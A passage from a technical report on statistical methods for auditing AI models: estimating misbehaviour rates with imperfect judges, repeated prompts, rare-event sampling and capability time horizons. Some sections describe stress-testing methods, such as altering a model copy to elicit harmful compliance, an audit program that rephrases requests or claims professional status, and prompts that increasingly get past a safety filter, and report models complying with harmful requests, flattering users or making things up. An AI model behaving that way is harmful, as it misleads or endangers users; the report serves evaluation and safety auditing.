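With too few simulations, the intervals contained the truth too often because they were too wide. From n^1.5 simulations upwards, they contained it about as often as they should, given that testing on 100 datasets leaves an uncertainty of a few percentage points. The same pattern held for datasets of 100 data points, where n^1.5 is only 1,000 simulations. SMC-ABC needed more than ten million simulations for one dataset of 1,000 data points.

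A training set that was large enough for 200 responses may therefore be too small for 2,000. If the required number of simulations grows as n^1.5, an auditor with ten times as many responses needs about 32 times as many simulations.

### Getting more from each simulation

Recent work tries to reduce the number of simulations by improving the summaries. One approach is to borrow knowledge from a network that someone has already trained on other data. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, use TabPFN, a network trained on a huge variety of synthetic tables to predict one column from the others. Their method works as follows:

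1. Give TabPFN a table of up to 1,000 simulations, with the simulated data as inputs and one parameter as the column to predict.
2. Feed in each simulated dataset and record TabPFN's internal representation of it.
3. Repeat for every parameter, then compress the combined representations to 64 numbers.
4. Train a flow to predict the posterior from these 64 numbers, without changing TabPFN.

The new method was compared with ordinary NPE, which learned its own 64 summaries, and with an earlier method that draws posterior samples directly from TabPFN, one parameter at a time. Each method had 10,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for validation. The earlier method scored best on 11 of 17 problems, the new one on four and ordinary NPE on two. On the ten problems from the 2021 benchmark, the new method's median score was 0.641, where lower is better. Taking the best of the three methods' scores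 on each problem gives a median of 0.577.

A pretrained network can therefore help when simulations are scarce, although these counts don't include SNPE. The new method's advantage was largest when irrelevant numbers were added to the data. It scored 0.582 on Two Moons with these additions.

Pickens and colleagues found that TabPFN's summaries often preserved the location and spread of each parameter's own posterior but lost how the parameters vary together. This might not matter to an auditor who needs only one rate, but it would matter to one who wants to know whether two rates are both high, because the answer depends on their joint distribution. On three types of time series, even the best method had a median score of 0.857, which is a reason for caution about feeding in an agent's logs step by step.

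Another approach combines a neural method with ABC. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, train one network to summarise the data and another to turn the summary into a posterior. They then keep the summary network and use ABC-MCMC to refine the posterior for the actual observation. ABC-MCMC is a Markov chain Monte Carlo random walk that runs the simulator at each proposed value of θ and can move there only if the simulated summary is close to the observed one. The walks start from samples of the network's posterior, so they begin in plausible regions and can cover several peaks if that posterior includes them.

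This division of labour makes sense when few simulations are available. A modest training set may be enough to learn which features of the data matter, even if it is too small to give an accurate posterior, and ABC can then use those few features as summaries. However, each step of the random walk runs the simulator again, so a fair comparison with SNPE has to count those runs as well as the training set. The refinement also reintroduces ABC's tolerance and has to be repeated for every new observation.

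Li and Tang also prove that, for independent data from some standard families of models, learned summaries keep the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy from growing faster than a power of n, the number of responses. Without a summary, a test with 2,000 responses has ten times as many inputs as one with 200, and the general theory predicts that learning slows drastically as inputs are added.

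Summaries may not need to be learned. *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) describes a method that passes short stretches of a time series through randomly chosen cosine functions and averages the results over time. The paper proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data and simulations, 2p + 1 of these averages are enough to identify p parameters, or nine for a model with four parameters. In tests with 10,000 simulations and up to 1,000 time steps, the random summaries performed about as well as the best learned ones and took less computing time. But the method did not reduce the number of simulations, and the proof requires the process to settle into a steady pattern, which an agent working towards the end of a task may never do.

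Some studies can justify a large training set because they use it many times. Liu, Everitt and Didelot (2026), in *Detection of local recombination and mutation hotspots in bacterial genomes*, trained single-round NPE on 50,000 simulations to estimate the mutation and recombination rates of individual genes. They preferred NPE to neural likelihood and ratio estimation, which would have required a separate Markov chain Monte Carlo run for each gene, and found that NPE gave the best combination of accuracy and speed. For a genome with 4,000 genes, 50,000 simulations is 12.5 per gene.

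They also varied the length of the gene during training and gave it to the network as an input, so one network handles genes of any length from 100 to 10,000 base pairs. An auditor could do the same with the number of responses and use one network for tests of different sizes.

### Which problems gain the most

The number of summaries has the largest effect on the gap between rejection ABC and the neural methods. For Two Moons, which has two summaries, the formula of Barber and colleagues suggests that rejection ABC would need roughly 16 million simulations to match SNPE's score at 100,000. A fast simulator could produce these in minutes. For the linear Gaussian problem, which has ten summaries, rejection ABC would need more than ten million simulations to match SNPE at 1,000. Both figures are rough extrapolations, but they explain why ABC remains practical for small problems with fast simulators.

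The number of parameters matters mainly because each parameter usually needs at least one summary. Neural methods lose most of their advantage if the analyst can estimate each parameter separately, as with the ten behavioural rates, but they keep it when every summary depends on several parameters, as in the Bernoulli regression.

Whether to use multiple rounds depends on how much narrower the posterior is than the prior. An analyst can check this with little compute by running single-round NPE first and comparing the two widths. If the posterior still covers most of the prior, further rounds will save few simulations. If it covers a hundredth of the prior, as in Two Moons, the next simulations should concentrate in that region.

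The length of each run determines whether needing fewer simulations saves time overall. Suppose rejection ABC needs ten million simulations, while SNPE needs 10,000 and an hour of training. SNPE is then faster if a run takes more than about 0.36 milliseconds. A few lines of code that simulate a judge's labels can run faster than that, in which case rejection ABC would finish first.

If each simulation makes 200 language model calls at a tenth of a cent each, the same ten million simulations would cost $2 million, and SNPE's 10,000 would cost $2,000.

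## Behavioural rates, common and rare

Most tests of behavioural rates don't need simulations. The auditor who got 6 flags in 200 responses, for instance, could use a binomial likelihood, which gives the exact posterior in one line. Real tests are usually more complicated, because auditors often send the same prompt several times and judges mislabel some responses. Both change the likelihood, but it can still be written as a formula.

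### Several responses to each prompt

A chatbot that picks its words at random may get a dose wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Suppose it gets the dose wrong 60% of the time on 5% of patient questions and never on the others, so that θ is 3%. If an auditor draws 200 questions and asks each one once, the share of wrong doses has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If the auditor draws 20 questions and asks each one ten times, the standard deviation is 3.0 points, because the result depends mostly on how many of the error-prone questions are among the 20. A binomial likelihood for 200 independent answers would give 1.2 points in both cases.

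A hierarchical model avoids this mistake. If the prompts' separate rates, θₘ, come from a Beta(a, b) distribution, the probability of r wrong answers in n attempts at one prompt is:

P(r | a, b) = C(n, r) × B(a + r, b + n − r) / B(a, b)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to place r wrong answers among n attempts and B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. The formula already averages over every possible θₘ. Multiplying it across the prompts gives the likelihood of a and b, and a laptop can evaluate this on a grid because there are only two unknowns. The behavioural rate is a/(a + b).

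The model also improves the estimates for individual prompts by partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the overall average. If a = 0.3 and b = 9.7, the average rate is 3%. A prompt with two wrong answers in ten then gets an estimate of 11.5% instead of 20%, and a prompt with none gets 1.5% instead of 0%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to end evaluations early. The tester stops repeating a prompt once its results are consistent enough, and skips the remaining prompts once the interval for the overall average is narrow enough.

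Kher and colleagues use a simpler model that gives each prompt its own beta prior, with no pooling. They treat the benchmark's prompts as a fixed set, so their results apply to those prompts and not to the population they came from. But with separate posteriors, they can estimate quantities that an average doesn't show, such as the number of prompts with a success rate above 90% or the lowest success rate on any prompt. They applied the model to four benchmarks.

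| Benchmark | System and behaviour | What repeated responses revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, 80 prompts | A judge prefers GPT-4o mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's | One run favoured GPT-4o mini on 41 prompts, but the judge prefers it more than 75% of the time on only 23 |
| GAIA, 27 web-search questions | GPT-5.4 nano answers correctly | One run got 17 right, but the success rate exceeds 90% on only about 6 |
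| ALFWorld, 15 household tasks in a text-based world | GPT-5.4 mini completes the task | One run failed 4 tasks, but the agent completes two of those in at least 10 of 15 attempts |
| JailbreakBench, 100 harmful requests | GPT-4o mini refuses | With probability 0.9, the model refuses at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time |

An agent will probably pass both a question it gets right 60% of the time and one it gets right 99% of the time, so a single run can't distinguish them. Averages hide other differences. On MT-Bench the two models look tied on average, but the judge reliably prefers each of them on a different set of about 20 prompts.

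### Choosing which prompt to repeat

Kher and colleagues also use the posteriors to decide which prompt to send next. Suppose the auditor wants to count the tasks on which an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, and starts with a uniform prior on each task's success rate. A task with ten successes in ten attempts has a 69% chance of being above the threshold, so another attempt could be informative. A task with two successes in ten has less than a one in ten million chance, so it isn't worth repeating. After each response, the algorithm picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction in the variance of the count.

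On GAIA and ALFWorld, this needed 43–44% fewer responses than cycling through the prompts in order, and on MT-Bench it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, it needed no fewer responses at a threshold of 95%, because the model almost always refuses nearly every request, which leaves few requests worth singling out. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer.

The adaptive method's advantage depends on how we measure accuracy. Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior from all the stored responses. On GAIA, with ten responses per question, cycling through the questions gave 3.4 times the error of the adaptive method. But the ratio was only 1.11 when they compared both methods with a simple count of the questions whose observed success rate was above the threshold. They point out that this count is itself noisy, since it rests on 20 responses per question.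 The adaptive method therefore needs fewer responses to reach the answer that the full set would give, but that answer may itself be inaccurate with only 20 responses per question.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. The expected share of flagged responses is then:

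flagged rate = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.98 and a true rate of 3%, the judge flags 4.6% of responses, and about 42% of the flags are false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which solves this equation for the true rate:

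rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected figure overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the crossover is at 16.7%. Most misbehaviour auditors care about is rarer than that, so an uncorrected count will usually overstate it.

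The correction can also produce impossible values. Two flags in 200 responses give an estimate of −1.1%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.98 would flag about four responses even if the model never misbehaved. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with a specificity of 0.968 and sets the estimate to zero whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of cases. A Bayesian analysis doesn't need this fix because its prior excludes negative rates. It still treats the number of flags as binomial, with the flagged rate as the probability. With a uniform prior, two flags in 200 put 95% of the posterior below a rate of 2.3%.

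Auditors rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, so they estimate them from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge labels n test responses, and the calibration set contains m₁ misbehaving responses and m₀ others. At a true rate of 3%, the m₁ term is very small, so nearly all the calibration error comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend taking a small pilot sample, then dividing the calibration set unevenly between the two kinds of response. For this judge, the best split is about 15 other responses for every misbehaving one.

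The next table applies the formula to show whether the judge helps at all when an auditor can collect 200 human labels and the true rate is 3%.

| How the auditor uses 200 human labels | Standard deviation of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| People label 200 random responses, with no judge | 1.21 points |
| Judge labels unlimited responses, calibrated on 100 responses of each kind | 1.55 points |
| Judge labels unlimited responses, calibrated on 188 harmless and 12 misbehaving ones | 1.16 points |
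| Judge labels unlimited responses, combined with human labels for 200 random ones | 0.85 points |

The last row uses PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it if the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the test responses than of the calibration responses. It does better because it uses the share of misbehaving responses in a random calibration set, which is evidence about θ. A Bayesian model of all the labels would use that evidence too.

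However, Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ can be biased when the calibration set does not resemble the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of misbehaving responses to differ between the two sets, so an auditor could calibrate a judge once and use it for many models, which would spread the cost of the human labels. This assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model, but a judge that learned to spot one chatbot's obvious errors may miss more plausible errors from its successor.

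A laptop can compute the likelihood for all these models, even in combination. If the auditor repeats prompts and also has an imperfect judge, each prompt adds an integral over its own θₘ, which is quick to compute numerically. Rejection ABC and SNPE could at best reproduce the same posterior more slowly.

### Where the likelihood goes missing

The likelihood remains usable in an adaptive test, where the auditor's choices depend on what the deployed model has already done. Given the results so far, the chance that the auditor picks a particular prompt next doesn't depend on θ, so it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and drops out of the posterior. Kher and colleagues can therefore choose prompts adaptively without a correction.

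Stopping early is harmless if the auditor keeps a full record. Suppose an auditing program holds 300 conversations with a deployed model, each of up to ten turns, and ends a conversation as soon as the model misbehaves. The model misbehaves in 60 of 2,700 turns. If every turn has the same chance θ of misbehaviour, the likelihood is θ⁶⁰ × (1 − θ)²⁶⁴⁰, with no term for the stopping rule. A uniform prior then gives a posterior mean of 2.3% per turn.

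The likelihood becomes intractable when the auditing program learns during the audit and the record omits what it learned. Suppose the program has eight approaches, such as rephrasing the request or claiming to be a professional, and more often chooses those that worked in earlier conversations. The company then removes any conversation that contains personal data, which long conversations are more likely to do, and publishes only a few totals. The probability of those totals is a sum over every possible history of the audit. Eight choices at each of 2,700 turns give about 10²⁴³⁸ sequences. Merging sequences to shorten the sum is impractical, because the program's next choice depends on the past successes and failures of all eight approaches.

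An analyst could set up SNPE for this audit as follows.

| Part | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| θ | Four numbers: the average chance that an approach works on the first turn, how much the approaches differ, how the chance changes with each further turn, and the chance per turn that personal data appear |
| Simulator | Draws a strength for each approach, plays 300 conversations by the program's known rule, stops each at its first success, removes those with personal data and adds up the totals |
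| Summaries | Conversations remaining, successes, average number of turns to a success, successes in the first 100 conversations and successes in the last 100 |

The last two summaries are informative because a program that learns improves only if some approaches work better than others. Each draw from the final posterior gives the quantity the company probably wants, such as the chance that an ordinary user, who doesn't learn between conversations, sees the behaviour within ten turns.

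One simulated audit takes a few thousand random draws, or perhaps a few milliseconds of computing time. At that speed, a single round of NPE with 100,000 simulations is practical, and the analyst could reuse the network for the next audit. Rejection ABC with regression adjustment may also work with five summaries. The multiple rounds of SNPE would be worthwhile mainly if the simulator had to run a language model instead of making random draws.

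If the company also released a log showing whether each turn succeeded, the analyst could use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, even if the log didn't show which approach the program used. The analyst would treat the missing approaches as extra unknowns, and alternate between drawing the approaches given θ and the log, and drawing θ given the approaches. This requires a formula for the joint probability of the log and the approaches, which exists here because the program's rule is known. Kher and colleagues describe a sampler of this kind for judges that give scores from 1 to 5. It treats each score as a rounded version of a hidden continuous rating and draws the hidden ratings along with the other unknowns.

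The method is much harder to use when only totals are published. The sampler would have to move between entire histories that add up to exactly those totals, and changing one early approach alters the probability of every later choice. SNPE avoids this problem because it only needs to simulate histories forwards.

### Zero events in n trials

The prompts may also produce no misbehaviour. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 200 clean responses, the bound is 1.5%. An auditor needs 30,000 clean responses to get the bound below one in 10,000, and three million to get it below one in a million.

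Changing the inference method won't lower this bound. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior after 200 clean responses is Beta(1, 201), which puts 95% of its probability below 1.5%. Rejection ABC and SNPE both approximate that posterior, so if either gives a much lower bound from the same prior and responses, its approximation is inaccurate. A more optimistic prior would lower the bound, but without any more evidence from the test.

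A judge that misses some cases raises the bound to about 3/(n × sensitivity). With a sensitivity of 0.2, 200 unflagged responses show only that the rate is below 7.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from a deployed agent that handles transactions, where the judge flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this, because it can't give a rate above zero when there are no flags. A count of zero flags can't bound the true rate on its own, because the bound depends on the judge's sensitivity, which only human labels can supply.

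When a behaviour is rare, most of the responses a judge flags can be false alarms. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag about 600 harmless responses out of 30,000 and two or three misbehaving ones. People can check the flagged responses and remove the false alarms, but the auditor still has to pay for all 30,000 queries.

### Sampling from an altered copy

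To learn more from fewer queries, an auditor has to change which responses the test collects. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample responses from the copy and then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p_original(x) / p_altered(x)

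Here h(x) is 1 if the judge flags response x and 0 otherwise. The ratio gives less weight to a response that the altered copy produces more often than the original would. SNPE-B uses the same kind of weight to correct for its proposal, but applies it to values of θ rather than to responses.

In an ideal case, sampling from the copy takes far fewer responses than sampling directly from the original. Suppose the original misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, the copy misbehaves once in five, and every misbehaving response is 2,000 times more probable under the copy. Of 500 samples from the copy, about 100 will misbehave, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate will have a relative error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses for the same accuracy, and 500 direct samples would probably contain no misbehaviour.

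Real alterations are less even. If the copy misbehaves in ways the original rarely would, most of its responses get almost no weight and a few can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by blending the copy with the original and choosing the version whose misbehaviour best matches the original's. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

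They tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made things up in answer to harmless but leading questions. The method's advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

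The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so they are a weak check on probabilities below one in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated a probability of about five in a trillion for Phi-4, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

Each probability also applies only to one exact wording. A harmless-looking rephrasing of the same request raised Phi-4's probability to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk for many queries and combine the results to describe a population of users. For example, if one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries has a risk that high is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. They found that predictions of this kind held up on rephrased requests they had set aside.

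The main obstacle for an outside auditor is access. The importance weights require the probability that both models give to every word of a response, and Angell and colleagues also need the model's own weights to make the altered copy. The developer has access to both, but an auditor who sees only text does not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a different approach to rare outputs, but it samples from the model's internal activations, so such an auditor can't use it either.

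### Rising levels of severity

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method that needs only prompts and responses. Their method, RareTrap, requires a behaviour with degrees of severity, and they mainly study responses that run on for 20,000 tokens or more. It splits one small probability into several larger ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(severe | last level)

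The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution, send them to the deployed model and measure the length of each response.
2. Set level 1 at the length that the longest 10% of responses reach.
3. Change those 100 prompts at random in small steps, rejecting any change whose response falls below level 1, until there are 1,000 prompts again. This takes 900 new queries.
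4. Set level 2 at the longest 10% of the new responses, and repeat until at least 10% of a set reaches 20,000 tokens.
5. Multiply the fractions.

The random moves in step 3 form a Markov chain that follows the original prompt distribution within the current level, so each fraction estimates the probability of reaching the next level from the current one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would have found only one or two such responses.

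If the 1,000 prompts at each level were independent, this estimate would have a relative error of about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match it. The true saving in queries is smaller, because prompts descended from the same parent resemble one another. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They do not claim accuracy at probabilities much lower than those they checked.

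RareTrap uses subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail. SMC-ABC follows the same pattern but lowers a tolerance instead of raising a severity level.

| | RareTrap | SMC-ABC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the algorithm varies | The prompt | θ |
| What it runs at each step | The deployed model | The simulator |
| What becomes stricter | The severity that a response must reach | The distance allowed between simulated and observed summaries |
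| What the analyst wants | The probability of reaching the last level | The values of θ that reach the last level |

*Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (Chiachio, Beck and colleagues, 2014) explicitly connects ABC to rare-event estimation. In its algorithm, ABC-SubSim, the "rare event" is a simulated dataset that closely matches the real one, and each tolerance is set so that the closest 20% of the previous simulations fall within it. The accepted values of θ approximate the posterior. The product of the fractions of simulations within each tolerance estimates the probability of a match, which analysts can use to compare simulators. Developers can likewise study RareTrap's final prompts or use them as test cases.

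However, SMC-ABC saves only simulator runs, while RareTrap saves queries to the deployed model, which are what limits an auditor of rare behaviour.

A similar technique can help ABC when there are many summaries to match. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) holds θ fixed and varies the simulator's hidden random quantities, moving through closer and closer matches to estimate the probability of a match at that θ. An analyst could do this with a short program that imitates a test, but it would be difficult with a deployed model, whose random choices the analyst cannot control.

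### Which prompts the probability describes

RareTrap's probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts. RareTrap makes each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them to 40 tokens, using a second, usually smaller model's representation of its vocabulary. This lets the algorithm change a prompt in small steps and keep track of how probable it is. But the prompts are strings of loosely related word fragments, which few patients would send to a chatbot.

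The choice of the second model greatly affects the measured rate. Eshra and colleagues found that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts generated from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of prompts from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

Holding the prompt distribution fixed allows comparisons between models. On prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate of overlong responses among ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. A provider's safeguards can still affect these comparisons. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the share fell to about 30% by the fourth level as the algorithm moved towards prompts that got through.

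To estimate the rate of wrong doses among real patients, an auditor would also need a realistic distribution of questions that an algorithm can change in small steps, and a way to grade near misses. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision for sufficiently rare behaviours. If the judge reports only whether a dose was right or wrong, the algorithm has no intermediate levels between an ordinary response and a failure. A judge that measured how far each dose was from the correct one could supply these levels, provided that small errors tend to occur on questions similar to those that produce dangerous errors. Without such a scale, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 responses with no wrong doses.

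## Capability thresholds

An agent may complete nearly every task that takes a programmer five minutes and almost none that take a week, so a single success rate describes it poorly. A capability threshold, usually the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is more informative.

Testers estimate a threshold by fitting a success curve. If we measure a task's difficulty by the time t that a skilled person needs for it, the usual curve is:

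P(success at length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The parameter θ now has two parts, h and β. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is h, because the exponent is zero when t = h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls with task length, since each doubling divides the odds of success by e^β. For example, with h at one hour and β at 0.8, the agent passes 83% of 15-minute tasks and 17% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives thresholds for other success rates, such as the 80% point, which is h × 2^(−1.386/β), or 18 minutes in this example.

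### A test with 40 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts eight tasks at each of five lengths, once each.

| Task length | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed, out of 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the attempts are independent, the likelihood is a product of five binomial terms:

p(x | h, β) = Π C(8, yₖ) × pₖ^yₖ × (1 − pₖ)^(8 − yₖ)

where yₖ is the number of passes at length k and pₖ is the height of the curve there. For the prior, let β be 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 with equal probability, and let h lie anywhere from 4 minutes to 16 hours, with every doubling equally probable. We can compute the likelihood at 17 values of h for each slope, 51 values in all, and normalise them as in the first table of this report. A spreadsheet is enough.

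The posterior for h is centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of 0.63 doublings and a 95% interval from about 25 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. The slope is 0.8 with probability 82% and 0.4 with probability 16%.

The tester can now run eight more tasks. The next table shows how the standard deviation of log₂ h changes with where those tasks are placed, and how much of that change depends on not knowing the slope.

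| Data | Slope unknown | Slope known to be 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original 40 tasks | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 8 more one-hour tasks, 4 passed | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 8 more four-minute tasks, all passed | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 8 more four-minute tasks, 7 passed | 0.64 | 0.55 |

When the slope is known, tasks near the 50% point are much more useful for estimating h than easy ones. The agent would almost certainly pass a four-minute task whether h was 50 or 70 minutes, so a pass barely helps distinguish the two values.

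When the slope is unknown, the easy tasks help more, because eight passes make the shallowest slope less probable. But a single failure raises the probability of the shallowest slope from 16% to 22% and leaves the tester slightly less certain about h than before the extra tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the best-known threshold of this kind. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. To estimate how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long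 a model works on it, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR (2026) fits h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood. The 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's term in the log-likelihood by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get an interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time.

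The intervals are now very wide for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite were near the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured human times. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

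METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A program can't check such work, so the judge's errors matter again.

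### What the interval leaves out

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 assumes that the logistic curve is right and that the human times are exact. The effect of the first assumption is clearest on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only with a shallow slope. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. This happened because the curve became steeper and there were few very long tasks to constrain its far end.

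A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the software penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% point and 2 at the 80% point. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on held-out task families, which suggests that a single model's data don't determine its slope well.

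The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than they appear, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.6, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The horizon's doubling time across model generations changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

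The likelihood is still tractable in all these cases. An analyst could treat each task's true length as a hidden quantity and integrate over it, which adds one easy numerical integral per task. A different curve only changes the formula for pₖ.

### Item response theory

METR's model is a special case of item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams in which the questions differ in difficulty. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is:

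P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A low aⱼ can indicate a faulty question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. The Rasch model, a simpler version, gives every question the same discrimination. METR's curve replaces the difficulty with log₂ t and the ability with log₂ h, so the threshold is in hours instead of on an arbitrary scale.

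The likelihood of all the answers is the product of these probabilities for correct answers and their complements for wrong ones. If other models have already taken the test, the analyst can estimate the questions' parameters from those models' answers and hold the parameters fixed. The posterior for a new model's ability then has only one dimension, so the analyst can compute it on a grid of a few hundred points. Estimating thousands of question parameters at the same time takes longer, but Markov chain Monte Carlo can do it. Hofmann and colleagues used it to fit question parameters to the answers of 102 models.

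### Repeated runs and the flat stretch

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that answers are independent once we know the abilities and difficulties. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 26 models. If repeated runs of the same model on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. METR likewise reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

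If the correlation between runs of one task is ρ, n runs are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, six runs are equivalent to about 1.7.

Nguyen and Fithian add this correlation to the model, along with a hidden difficulty for each task and each family. They also replace the straight line between log₂ t and difficulty with a flexible curve. The likelihood then contains integrals over the hidden difficulties, and they approximate these integrals numerically. Their horizons predicted held-out results better than those from the shared-slope version of METR's model on all 12 measures they used.

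The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people anywhere in that range are about equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch at longer task lengths, and the present data can't show whether it does.

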